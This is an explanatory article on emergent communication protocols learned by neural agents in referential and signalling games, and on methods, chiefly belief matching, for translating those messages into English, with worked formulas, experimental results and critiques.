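# Translating the Learned Messages of Artificial Agents into Natural Language

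## What emergent protocols are and why they need translating

An emergent protocol is a system of messages that artificial agents, usually neural networks, develop because it helps them succeed at a task, without anyone teaching them what the messages mean. One agent has information that another needs, a channel connects them, and both earn the same reward when the task goes well. The messages mean nothing at the start of training, but by the end they often carry enough information for the agents to perform the task almost perfectly. The people who built the agents still cannot read these messages, and translating a protocol means finding human words for them. Some researchers study such protocols for clues to how human language began. Others want to build machines that people can talk to, or at least to know what information the machines are exchanging.

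### One round of a referential game

Most of this work uses some form of the referential game, in which a sender sees a target and sends a message, and a receiver must pick the target out from other items, called distractors. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built a version from photographs of 463 ordinary things such as cats, apples and cars. Suppose the computer draws photographs of a dog and a car and makes the car the target. The sender receives both as lists of numbers from an image-recognition network, with the target always first to identify it. It sends one symbol, such as symbol 7, from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets that symbol and the same two photographs, unmarked and in random order, and chooses one. Both agents score 1 if it chooses the car and 0 if it chooses the dog.

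A receiver that ignored the message would be right half the time. After 50,000 training games, the pairs were right in 99 or 100 percent of test rounds. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) made the game much harder by using 127 distractors that the sender never saw. Its best-known pair still found the target 95.65 percent of the time.

The score depends only on which photograph the receiver picks. If a pair has settled on symbol 7 for cars and symbol 3 for dogs, swapping the two symbols in both the sender's output and the receiver's input leaves the result of every round unchanged. A protocol that uses 10 symbols has 10! = 3,628,800 such relabellings, all with the same score. Only chance in training determines which one the agents learn, so nothing ties a symbol to a human word. This is still the usual arrangement. *Emergent Language as an Approach to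 Conscious AI* (2026) describes a typical set-up as one in which agents learn their protocol entirely through reinforcement learning, with no supervision of message content.

The reward also leaves open what the symbols distinguish, which is a harder problem for translation. In a game with two photographs, one symbol could mean "the target is the brighter picture" and another "the target is the darker one". Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that agents could compare average pixel intensity in patches of the two images, a strategy that might need as few as two symbols. If the agents have only relabelled familiar categories, such as using 7 for cars, a dictionary is enough to translate them. It is much less clear how a dictionary should define a symbol whose use depends on a difference in brightness between two patches.

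### From signalling games to neural networks

The philosopher David Lewis described the ancestor of this game in *Convention* (1969). In his signalling game, a sender knows the state of the world, a receiver does not, and both do well if the receiver's action suits the state. Lewis wanted to explain how a convention could arise without anyone meeting to agree on it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises his account of a convention as a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group, where other solutions would also have worked. In his foreword to Lewis's book, W. V. Quine illustrated this arbitrariness by writing that "the syllable 'big' could have meant 'small' for all we care".

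Game theorists later studied such games under the name "cheap talk". They found that some stable outcomes had a precise language, some a vague one, and some none. Computer simulations in the 1990s used simple, largely hand-built agents. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and separately Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, in the same year, showed that deep networks could learn protocols from scratch. Lazaridou's experiments with photographs and Havrylov and Titov's with strings of symbols followed within about a year. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), from the same period, treated reading such messages as a translation problem.

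### Three kinds of message

The agents' channel may carry a single discrete symbol, a sequence of symbols, or a vector of real numbers. The type of channel determines what a translator has to work with and how the agents can learn.

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, in which the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. This requires the error to vary smoothly with the weights. There is nothing between symbol 7 and symbol 3, so the calculation can't get past the message to the sender. For single symbols, Lazaridou and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning. The sender gives every symbol a probability and draws one. The rule then makes that symbol more likely for that input if the round succeeds and less likely if it fails. The sender gets no information about which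 other symbol would have done better.

With sequences this kind of trial and error becomes very slow. Havrylov and Titov allowed up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which gives about 10^56 possible messages at full length. They turned to the Gumbel-softmax approximation, which replaces the drawn symbol with a blend of all the symbols. If p_k is the sender's probability for symbol k, and g_k is a random number from a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), then the share of symbol k in the blend is

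exp((log p_k + g_k) / τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all symbols.

As the temperature τ falls towards zero, the blend approaches a single symbol. At any higher temperature, the blend changes smoothly with the sender's weights, so backpropagation works again. But a blend can hold far more information than a symbol, and agents trained on blends lost up to 20 percent of their success rate when they had to use real symbols. Havrylov and Titov avoided this with a "straight-through" version, in which the receiver always gets the single top-scoring symbol and only the backward calculation treats it as a blend. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, although it did better when messages were one symbol long.

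When a message is a sequence of symbols, the translator does not know where the words are. Havrylov and Titov removed the most important symbol from each message and measured how much the receiver's probability for the target fell. The drop averaged 0.193, compared with 0.287 for a receiver trained on human captions. They suspect that their agents' symbols work more like letters or syllables than like words.

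Vector messages avoid the difficulty with discrete choices because the receiver's error passes straight back through the channel, and the sender's weights change according to how each number in the message affected that error. Lazaridou and Baroni remark that two agents connected in this way amount to one large network. Foerster and colleagues used a hybrid, DIAL, which sends noisy real numbers during training but turns each of them into a 0 or a 1 in use. The agents in Andreas and colleagues keep their vectors, each 64 numbers long, and the term "neuralese" for such messages comes from their paper. A translator can count how often each symbol occurs in a discrete protocol, but two vectors will hardly ever be exactly equal, so a translator of neuralese has no ready-made list of words to start from.

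### Why ordinary machine translation does not apply

Machine translation between human languages learns from parallel data, which exists because bilingual people have translated many texts. Nobody is bilingual in English and an emergent protocol, so no such translations exist for these protocols. Researchers can create pairs by showing people and agents the same picture and recording what each produces. But these pairs don't solve a second problem that Andreas and colleagues identify, which is that a person and an agent in the same situation may choose to say different things.

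Andreas and colleagues use the example of a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding, and each can send messages to the other. Suppose the agents report their exact coordinates at every step, while human players announce only when they enter or leave the intersection. Both strategies can work, but a system trained on pairs of agent and human messages would learn that a certain set of coordinates means "I'm entering", because the two messages often occur in the same situation. The usual criterion has this fault because it picks the human phrase with the highest probability given the agent's message. It therefore favours whatever people most often say in those situations, useful or not, over a rare phrase that fits exactly. Andreas and colleagues replace it with belief matching, which translates a message into the human utterance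 that leaves a listener with the most similar belief.

Field linguists also work out unknown human languages without parallel data, but they can ask questions and count on the speakers being human. Lazaridou and Baroni compare the study of emergent protocols to fieldwork with "an alien race", where no universal of human communication need hold. They also describe a game about fruits and tools in which the same agents used different codes for the same meanings, depending on which of them had to describe the fruit. Conversing with the agents is usually impossible too, because in nearly all the neural experiments that Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) list in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, one network only produces messages and the other only processes them. Starting the agents off with English is not enough, since further training for task success alone can pull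 their words away from English meanings, a process known as language drift.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Translation assumes that human language has equivalents for the agents' messages. One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners in the same world will arrive at largely the same high-level categories, including those people use. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that most physical systems have a short summary containing everything relevant to what happens far away. To predict a gearbox, for example, one needs the rotation angle of each gear but not the details of its atoms. The second is that the concepts of everyday human thought are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of learning systems will find roughly the same summaries.

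The argument for expecting this is that most details have little effect beyond their immediate surroundings. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each of the cat's hairs has no effect on the mouse that it could predict, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal to the mouse and would matter to almost anything else in the room.

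The hypothesis predicts that messages in emergent protocols about ordinary scenes will mostly relabel distinctions people already make, so a fairly short dictionary would cover them. If it is false, many messages will have no compact human equivalent, only a long description of when the agents send them. Chan, Lang and Jenner state the hypothesis a little more loosely, as the claim that different systems learn subsets of a common stock of abstractions. On that reading, an agent could have a natural category that English has no word for.

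Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make identical predictions about two observations, such as the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas. Each agent has an internal variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common. Identical predictions do not guarantee that one agent's variable translates into the other's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent can be sure its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, if and only if its own variable can be determined from either observation alone. Temperature meets this condition in a gas at equilibrium, because each part has the same temperature as the whole.

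Whether real learners end up with variables like that is a disputed empirical question (see the post *Abstractions are not Natural*). Chan, Lang and Jenner call the evidence from neural networks mixed, because separately trained image networks often develop similar internal features, but some features appear in one network and not in another. An untranslatable protocol from a referential game is also fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an agent that only has to tell a car from a dog is under much less pressure to learn such variables than one that has to predict how the world behaves.

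### Success, readability and shared categories

Researchers often conflate three questions: whether the agents succeed, whether people can read their messages, and whether the agents use human categories. The answer to one is weaker evidence about the others than it may seem.

Success is the easiest to measure. In a referential game, the message is the receiver's only clue to the target, so a score well above chance means that information got through. Lazaridou and Baroni cite work by Lowe and colleagues showing that, in richer tasks, a drop in score after removing the channel does not prove that the agents were communicating, because the extra network capacity might have helped them learn in some other way.

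A high success rate is weak evidence that agents' symbols match human categories. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most for each, then compared the groups with 20 human categories such as mammal and weapon. Between 19 and 46 percent of objects belonged to the majority category of their group, which is better than chance, but the same pairs of agents won 99 or 100 percent of their rounds. Some senders used only two symbols, which the team interpreted as a noisy division between living and non-living things. A later experiment casts doubt on that interpretation. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the same game with photographs and then tested them on blobs of random noise. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, the agents did nearly as well as before. Since the blobs showed no living things, the symbols were probably carrying comparisons of shallow visual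 properties.

Agents' messages can look like English without meaning what they would mean in English. In one experiment, Havrylov and Titov added a training penalty that pushed their agents' messages towards the statistics of English captions. The messages then consisted of English words in plausible order, but the penalty did not require the words to keep their usual meanings, and they warn that "red" might refer to blue. Such a protocol could divide colours exactly as humans do and still mislead every English speaker who read it.

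People can also guess correctly without sharing the agent's category. Lazaridou and colleagues gave one sender extra training in naming objects, then showed its words to human participants and asked which of two pictures each word went with. They chose correctly 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. For a picture of the sea, the sender's word was "dolphin", and all ten participants chose correctly. People also use words for related things, so the sender's category may have been close to the human one. But it could equally have been something like "large blue area", and the participants' answers don't show which it was.

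## Deciding when two messages mean the same

To translate an agent's message, a researcher must first decide what makes a human phrase the right translation. Andreas and colleagues compare three criteria. A phrase could match a message because people say it in the same situations in which agents send the message, because it leaves a listener with the same belief, or because it makes a listener do the same thing. The three criteria often lead to the same phrase, but when they don't, the choice depends on whether people want to understand the agents or only to work with them.

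### Situations, beliefs and actions

Ordinary machine translation matches messages used in the same situations. This takes little more than counting, but it can favour common phrases over accurate ones, as with the two cars at the intersection. In a talk, Andreas and colleagues gave the example of a person who looks at a difficult formula and says "not sure". Other people looking at the same formula sometimes say "dunno", but more of them say "yes", so counting would translate "not sure" as "yes".

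The belief criterion starts from an old idea in philosophy, that the meaning of a sentence is the conditions under which it is true. Andreas and colleagues make this probabilistic by defining the meaning of a message as the distribution of situations in which speakers send it, which is also what a well-informed listener should believe on receiving it. This definition takes into account the other situations in which people use a phrase. Many people say "yes" because they know that the answer is yes, so a listener who hears it may wrongly conclude that the speaker knows, whereas "dunno" doesn't give that impression. It works for vectors as well as words, since it only needs the probability of the message in each situation.

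The case for comparing actions is that the agents' reward depends on what they do, whatever they believe, and that an observer can see what they do. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) describes a speaker that sees a goal on a grid and sends four binary digits to a listener, which then moves. If the listener receives 0011 and goes right, right and up, an observer who assumes that it moves optimally can rule out every goal for which that route would not be optimal.

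The philosophers Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) make a similar distinction in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. They define a signal's informational content as the probability of each state of the world given the signal. Its functional content consists of the states that explain why sender and receiver keep using it. One of their examples is a vervet monkey's call that makes other monkeys run for the trees. If only one call in ten followed a real snake, a listener with accurate beliefs would think a snake unlikely. But the call persists because of the snakes, so its functional content is "Snake!".

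Informational content and belief matching both depend only on how often each state occurs and on what the sender does. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, points out that a signal can carry as much information as possible about the state while the receiver does the wrong thing every time. A belief-matching translator would translate that signal the same way if the receiver always did the right thing.

Andreas and colleagues choose beliefs anyway, because they want people to learn what the agents represent. A later experiment gives another reason to be wary of actions. In *Pragmatic Goal-Oriented Communications under Semantic-Effectiveness Channel Errors*, Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024) trained two sender-receiver pairs to steer an agent to a treasure, then connected the sender of one pair to the receiver of the other. One translator tried to reproduce the move that the sender's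 original partner would have made. Another aimed for the move that the receiver's training rated best. With no noise or randomness, the first translator did exactly as well as the sender's original pair, and the second did exactly as well as the receiver's. The second kind of translator can therefore hide the sender's mistakes, which people may need to see. Hüttebräucker and colleagues also note that a misread message may do no harm, because several moves can be equally good.

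### The belief formula and the translation score

Let x_a be the speaker's situation, x_b the listener's own observation (its context), and z the message. The listener's belief β is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x_a′) p(x_a′, x_b).

Here p(z | x_a) is the probability that a speaker in situation x_a sends z, and p(x_a, x_b) is the probability that the two players' situations occur together. The sum runs over every situation x_a′ the speaker could be in, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence.

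For example, suppose half of all speakers know that the answer to a question is yes and the other half have no idea. Those who know say "yes". Of those who don't, three quarters guess "yes" and the rest say "dunno". A listener who hears "yes" should assign a probability of (0.75 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 3/7, or about 0.43, to the speaker having no idea. After "dunno", this probability is 1. It is also 1 after "not sure", if only speakers with no idea say that.

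KL divergence measures how far the belief from a candidate translation z′ is from the belief from z:

KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)) = Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) log [p(x_a | z, x_b) / p(x_a | z′, x_b)].

For each situation, this measure takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages the results, weighted by the original message's probabilities. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. If "not sure" is translated as "dunno", the result is 0 nats; if it is translated as "yes", the result is log(7/3), or about 0.85 nats.

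Two messages can agree in one context and differ in another, so the translation score q is an average over contexts:

q(z, z′) = Σ p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)).

This sum runs over all combinations of speaker and listener situations. The weight p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) is proportional to p(x_a, x_b) p(z | x_a) p(z′ | x_a), so a combination counts more if it is common and both messages are likely in it. Andreas and colleagues estimate q by sampling and translate z as the phrase with the lowest estimate.

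The divergence is finite when a translation is vaguer than the original, but infinite when the translation rules out a situation the original allows. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use KL divergence in the same direction to compare language models' beliefs with correct ones, because they consider it worse to rule out a hypothesis that is still possible than to keep one that should be ruled out. They avoid infinite values by raising any probability below 10^-6 to that value.

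### Hexagons and levers

Andreas and colleagues use two toy languages to show that comparing messages by the beliefs they produce can give different results from comparing them by the actions they prompt. One language has separate words for squares, hexagons and circles. The other has only "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many", for shapes with many. The speaker sees a shape, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Language*, Andreas (2018) specifies that the circle is small and the other two shapes are large.

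If the three shapes are equally likely, the possible translations of "hexagon" compare as follows. The last column assumes that a listener who thinks both levers are equally good picks one at random.

| Message | Belief in square, hexagon, circle | Divergence from "hexagon" | Right lever for a hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | always |
| "many" | 0, ½, ½ | log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats | half the time |
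| "few" | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | always |

Belief matching picks "many". Matching actions picks "few", because a listener who expects a square pulls "large", which is right for a hexagon too. The belief behind that action is wholly false. With a floor of 10^-6 on probabilities, "few" would cost about 13.8 nats, twenty times as much as "many". (Strictly, q is undefined for "few", since no shape calls for both words and every weight is zero. The table gives the divergence between the beliefs themselves.)

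A speaker with three words and a listener with two succeed in two-thirds of rounds with a belief-matching translator, and in five-sixths if the translator falsely turns "hexagon" into "few". But a person who read the false translations would conclude that the speaker cannot tell hexagons from squares, although it has separate words for them.

Players using the smaller language are right only two-thirds of the time because it sorts the shapes by number of sides, not because it has too few words. The lever game has only two acts, so two words would be enough for perfect play if they sorted the shapes by size. Skyrms describes a case where the shortage does set the limit. With three states, three possible acts and only two signals, players can be right at most two-thirds of the time.

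### How much reward a translation can lose

Matching beliefs can still limit the loss of reward. Proposition 1 in Andreas and colleagues covers a game with one message and one action, where the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on x_a, x_b and the action. The listener is rational, meaning that it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. The proposition is that if q(z, z′) is at most D, a listener who receives the translation z′ earns on average at most √(2D) less than one who understands z.

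The proof uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same event.

1. Pinsker's inequality states that KL divergence is at least 2δ². The average of 2δ² over contexts is therefore at most D.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The average of δ is therefore at most √(D/2).
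3. Take the action that is best given z. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected reward under the belief from z′ is at most δ lower.
4. A rational listener who receives z′ takes the action that looks best under that belief, which must look at least as good as the action in step 3.
5. The true probabilities are those given z. Judged by them, the listener's chosen action can be worth up to δ less than it seemed. The total loss is at most 2δ, which averages at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

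A score of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2. At a score of 0.5 the limit is 1, which has no effect because a reward between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than 1. For "hexagon" and "many" the formula gives about 1.18. A sharper inequality would not help, because δ is 0.5 in this case, so 2δ is 1. The loss can be that large, since a listener who always pulls "small" when undecided will get every hexagon wrong.

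The published proof, which Andreas repeats in his thesis, also has a gap. The first two steps average over contexts in which both messages are likely, but the later steps average over all contexts in which the listener has to act. Suppose the players see either two cups or two plates, one big and one small, and the agent uses a single symbol for the big cup and the small plate. The only target that this symbol shares with the English phrase "the big one" is the big cup. All the weight in q then falls on cups, where the beliefs agree, so q is 0 and the proposition implies no loss. But whenever the plates come up, the translation leads the listener to pick the wrong one, and the symbol's success rate drops from 100 to 50 percent. The proof works if D limits the average divergence over all contexts in which the agent sends z, or if there is only one context, as in the lever game.

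### Finding one strategy among many

People who play the same game don't all talk the same way. Some drivers might give their position on the map, and others their position relative to something else. Proposition 2 concerns an agent whose strategy matches only one of these human strategies. Suppose every agent message has a counterpart in that strategy with a score of 0, and all phrases from the other strategies score above 0. Belief matching then translates every message into the matching strategy, because it chooses the phrase with the lowest score. This holds however few people use that strategy, whereas counting would favour the majority's phrases.

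The proposition requires the human strategies to be disjoint, meaning they share no phrases. Without this condition, rarity matters again. If only a tenth of the people who say "left" mean what the agent means, and the rest are describing some other situation, a listener gives the agent's meaning a probability of 0.1, and the phrase's penalty is log 10, about 2.3 nats. Andreas and colleagues think disjoint strategies are common, and mention players who describe colours by lightness or by hue. The assumption seems less safe for short everyday words, since "left" could mean the left side of the map or the driver's own left. They also consider strategies that are disjoint only within each situation, in which case the translation is a blend of strategies weighted by context. The proposition gives no guarantee when the closest human strategy only approximates the agent's.

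### What belief matching assumes

The belief formula needs a known set of situations with known probabilities. The designer of a game can supply both, but they are much harder to supply outside games. Filbry and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested language models on a guessing game in which the answer could be any animal. No model could list a probability for every animal, so they kept a changing shortlist, which they call a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating. Translations will also miss any category that researchers leave out of their list of situations. If the list contains only "square", "hexagon" and "circle", two messages that differ only in what they convey about the picture's brightness produce the same belief, and belief matching treats them as synonyms.

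Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor agents compute these beliefs explicitly. For people, a single step of Bayes' rule is a reasonable approximation on average. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* found that multiplying a word's literal likelihood by the prior probability predicted listeners' choices in one-shot online games at least as well as a model in which listeners reason about how informative the speaker means to be. But individual listeners vary, and no single belief can represent them all. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, some participants chose the one object the message did not describe, such as a blue circle because it was the only object that was not red.

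A listener may also be a language model. Filbry and colleagues found that such models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. Proposition 1 also requires the listener to act optimally on its belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, estimated the beliefs of three open-weight models from their internal activity during games with hidden information. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 percent of games. These were general-purpose models, and Andreas and colleagues expect a flexible network trained on the game itself to come close to rational play. Still, a listener that acts like the models Sobotka and colleagues tested could lose reward even if the beliefs matched perfectly.

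Finally, human phrases have to cover the distinctions that the agents make. Belief matching always returns the best phrase available, even if it is a poor match, so a translation means little without its score. If an agent has a message for exactly one of ten equally likely situations that English covers with one phrase, the mismatch is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Translating from a vaguer language into a more precise one is worse. Every word of the three-word shape language rules out something that "many" allows, so the mismatch is infinite for all three. English speakers can get round this by saying "a hexagon or a circle", but a translator that chooses from a fixed list of short phrases cannot. Andreas and colleagues allowed only the 50 most frequent two-word phrases for birds, and only messages of one to three words that players had sent more than three times for the driving game. A poor score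 in the driving game could mean that English has no short phrase for the agent's category, or only that too few players used it in 382 games.

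## Building a dictionary by matching listener beliefs

To build a dictionary from the belief criterion, Andreas and colleagues needed to know what agents and people say in known situations. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Record agents playing the game with each other, and collect what people say when they play it or describe the same things.
2. Fit a small neural network to the human data. Given a state, it returns the probability that a person would use each phrase on a fixed list. Fit a second network that estimates how likely an agent in that state is to send a particular vector.
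3. Draw a sample of states from the game, each with the listener's own observation. For each one, also draw other states that the speaker could be in, as far as the listener can tell. In a referential game, this means the state in which the distractor is the target.
4. Take the agent's message and one candidate phrase, and use the samples to estimate the translation score q, the weighted average divergence between the beliefs that the two produce.
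5. Do the same for every phrase on the list and choose the one with the lowest average.

Suppose a listener sees a magenta square and an olive one, and each is equally likely to be the target. The agent's message is nine times as likely when the target is magenta, so the listener should believe "magenta" with probability 0.9. People call 4 percent of magenta squares "hot" (as in hot pink) and 1 percent of olive ones, so hearing "hot" gives a belief of 0.8. The divergence between the two beliefs is about 0.04 nats. If people call 1 percent of magenta squares "grey" and 4 percent of olive ones, the divergence for "grey" is about 1.15 nats, so "hot" is the better translation. If people said "hot" a tenth as often for both colours, its divergence would not change, because the belief depends only on the ratio.

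The search is brute force. On a slide from their talk, Andreas and colleagues show four candidate translations for a driving message: "going north" scores 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "I'm done" 0.2 and "after you" 9.7. The dictionary entry is "I'm done", which has the lowest score. The same score can be used to find an agent message for a human phrase.

### The noisy channel and the short phrase list

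While the agents trained, Andreas and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of the 64 numbers in a message. Foerster and colleagues had already found that noise helped agents learn. The noise also makes the translation score usable. Without it, an agent with the same memory and observation would always send the same vector, and an agent in any other state would almost certainly send a different one, so every message would identify a single state. Belief matching would then pick the phrase that most strongly indicated that state, even if the listening agent treated a whole group of such vectors alike.

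With noise, states with similar noiseless vectors can produce the same message. If two states have noiseless vectors 0.3 apart, a message that equals the first vector is 61 percent as likely to come from the second state as from the first. At a distance of 1.2, that falls to 0.03 percent. The noise level therefore determines how different two vectors must be before the translator treats them as different messages. The agents learned to communicate through the same noise, so they could not rely on much finer differences either.

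The phrase list has to be short because the network that models human speech has a separate output for each phrase. To learn when people use a phrase, the network needs examples of it in enough states, and a belief based on a single use would be little more than a guess. For colours, the list contained every word that occurred at least five times in the data, and the limits for birds and driving were similar. Andreas and colleagues also gave all phrases the same prior probability, so common phrases had no advantage at the start.

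### Colours, birds and cars

They tested the dictionary on two referential games and the driving game. In the colour game, both players see two colours, each represented by three numbers for lightness and hue. The human words come from a survey by the webcomic XKCD, in which people typed names for patches of colour. The bird game uses photographs, each converted into 256 numbers by a network trained to classify birds. Its human words come from written descriptions of the same photographs. In both cases, people named one colour or described one bird outside the game, without knowing what a listener would have to tell it apart from.

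For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues recorded pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, playing for $0.25 each per game. Each pair drove on an 8 × 8 grid with one of five road layouts. The team told the drivers that they were in thick fog and could not see the other car, but could talk to its driver. At each step a driver could move forward or back, turn left or right, or wait. The workers sent more than 2,000 messages over 382 games, of which the team kept 100 for testing.

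The first test measures whether a listener forms the right belief. The listener gets a translated message and two possible states, and has to say which one the speaker was in, so guessing would be right half the time. When the message is in English, a simple regression model stands in for a human listener. It scores how well a set of words fits a state, ignoring their order. Andreas and colleagues report that the model matched real people's judgments 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for both birds and driving, and conclude that it is a reasonable stand-in. But their results give the same three numbers as the model's success rate on untranslated human messages, so they probably compared its choices with the states people had been describing, not with the choices of human listeners.

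The second test, used only for the driving game, measures whether an agent can cooperate with a person through the translator. A program replays every move and message from a recorded human game, while an agent drives the other car and receives the human's messages in translation. Andreas and colleagues call the replayed human "deaf" because it does not react to anything the agent sends. The test therefore covers only translation from English into neuralese.

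### What the translations achieved

Andreas and colleagues compared belief matching with random translation and with a "direct" method, which uses the criterion of ordinary machine translation. The table shows how often the listener identified the speaker's state. Random translation scored 0.50 in every game.

| Speaker and listener | Translation | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
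| Agent to agent | none | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to simulated person | none | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to simulated person | direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to simulated person | belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Person to agent | direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person to agent | belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching beat the direct method in all six comparisons. It did best when translating agents' messages about colours and birds into English, where the simulated person understood the translations about as well as it understood real people. It understood the colour translations slightly better, at 0.86 against 0.83. Andreas and colleagues take this to mean that the agents had found a more effective strategy than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. That seems right, but the people were at a disadvantage because the survey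 showed them only one colour, while an agent could see both colours when choosing its message.

The driving results are much weaker. Human messages raised the simulated listener's score from 0.50 to 0.77, but translated agent messages raised it only to 0.57, about a quarter of that gain. Direct translation did worse than chance in both directions. The game itself is partly responsible, since even two agents with a shared protocol reached only 0.85.

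In the test of cooperation, the agent earned an average reward of 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random translation. Two agents playing together earned 1.93, though this is not quite a fair ceiling because they can respond to each other and a replayed human cannot. The agent completed 67 percent of games with either belief matching or direct translation, and 64 percent with random translation. Two agents completed 71 percent, and two people completed 77 percent. If each of the 100 test games counts once, belief matching led to three more completed games than random translation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for belief matching therefore comes mainly from the first test.

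### Where the dictionary fails

The published examples list the best phrases in order but omit their scores, so readers cannot tell how well any phrase fits. For one pair of birds, the best translations of the agent's message were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown". For another, they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas, Dragan and Klein conclude that the agents seem to tell birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. But the translator could only select from a list of 50 phrases, and if most of those name a size or a colour, nearly any protocol would have looked this way. Even a message about the texture of the background would have received a bird phrase. The scores could help reveal such a mismatch, and so could the beliefs, which readers can view for both kinds of message using a page in the released code.

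The bird example also shows a limitation of using a fixed list of phrases. The dictionary can only offer "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown" as alternative translations, although they are not synonyms. The agent's message may mean all three together, or something that large birds and black-winged birds have in common. Andreas and colleagues left the invention of new phrases to future work.

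Different messages can also get the same translation, because the procedure translates each message separately. In the colour game, the five best words for one example were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple", and another example had the same five with "rose" and "violet" swapped. A reader who saw only the top word would not know whether the agents distinguished the two cases. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019), which studies translation between English and German, proposes a criterion that would discourage this. It favours translations that let a listener pick out the original sentence from several others, so it penalises giving two sentences the same translation. A similar rule for emergent protocols would keep the agents' distinctions visible, but it might do so by choosing a less accurate phrase.

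Belief matching also has a problem in games with many steps. An agent's message depends on its memory as well as its current observation, but Andreas and colleagues left memory out of the network that predicts agent messages, to simplify the calculation. In the driving game, a state consists of the car's position and direction, its goal and the map. If a message means "I let you go first last time", the dictionary can capture only what the message reveals about where the car is now. People may also reply "OK" in almost any position, so a listener learns hardly anything from it about the speaker's state. Belief matching would therefore rate "OK" as a good translation of any message that reveals nothing about position, including a request. This could be one reason for the poor driving results, although Andreas and colleagues did not test it.

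Any dictionary also assumes that a message means roughly the same thing each time. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that agents may not use symbols consistently across contexts and turns, and describe agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took, regardless of what the messages were. A dictionary gives an inconsistent message a single entry based on an average, and has no entry for the number of turns.

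No real person read a translated message in any of these tests, and the simulated listener learned from the same human data as the translator. If people in that data used a word oddly, the translator would use it the same way and the simulated listener would understand it, but a new reader might not. The bird experiment is also difficult to repeat, because the team says in its code notes that it is still trying to find out where its file of bird annotations came from. The driving data is available in full.

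### Later versions of the criterion

Andreas and Klein, two of the same researchers, revised the method in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017). They used a game in which the speaker sees up to 20 objects and has to tell the listener which of them belong to a target set. They had 4,170 human descriptions, such as "all the pieces that are not tan arches", each paired with a logical formula that a computer could apply to any scene. They trained a network to play the game without any language data, with an encoder as the speaker and a decoder as the listener.

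Andreas and Klein compared which objects each message picks out in many different scenes, rather than comparing probabilities. One scene isn't enough, because if the green objects in it happen to be the triangles, "green" and "triangle" select the same set, even though they would select different sets in another scene. They took a message that the encoder had produced for one scene, gave it to the decoder along with other scenes, and recorded which objects the decoder selected. They also recorded which objects in those scenes were selected by the logical formula for the most common human description of the original targets. This version needs no separate model of what the agent says in each state, because the decoder is already trained and its interpretation of a message can be observed directly. But it requires a logical formula for every human phrase.

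The human description predicted 92 percent of the decoder's decisions about single objects and 63 percent of its selections for whole scenes. For 35 percent of messages, the description and the decoder agreed on every object in every scene. Andreas and Klein compared this with a rule that selects only objects identical to one of the original targets. The rule predicted 74 percent of decisions about single objects and matched the decoder completely for 5 percent of messages. So the agents' messages often generalised as a human description would, although about two-thirds differed from the description on at least one object. This generalisation is better evidence of shared categories than success in the original scene.

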